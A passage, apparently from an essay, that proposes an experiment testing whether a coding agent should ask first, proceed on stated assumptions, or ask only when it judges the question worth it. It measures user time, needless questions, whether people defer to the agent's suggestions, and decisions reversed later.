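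The missing experiment would use people's own requests about software they depend on. It should include both developers and managers who don't read code. For each request, the researchers would randomly choose whether the agent asked first, proceeded on stated assumptions, or asked only when it judged the answer worth the interruption. The agent and its standing instructions would otherwise stay the same. Some requests should leave out nothing important, so that the researchers could count needless questions.

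Researchers would have to record how long people spent answering, how long they took to return to their other work, and whether they opened the agent's list of assumptions. Where two options were equally safe, researchers could randomly choose which to mark as recommended. If people's choices followed the mark, their answers would reflect the agent's suggestion more than what they wanted.

The tests would also have to continue after the code was finished. The researchers would ask which decisions people had reversed, how long the repairs took, and whether anyone else had been affected. For the bookings export, that would mean waiting at least until the accounts team had closed its books for January.
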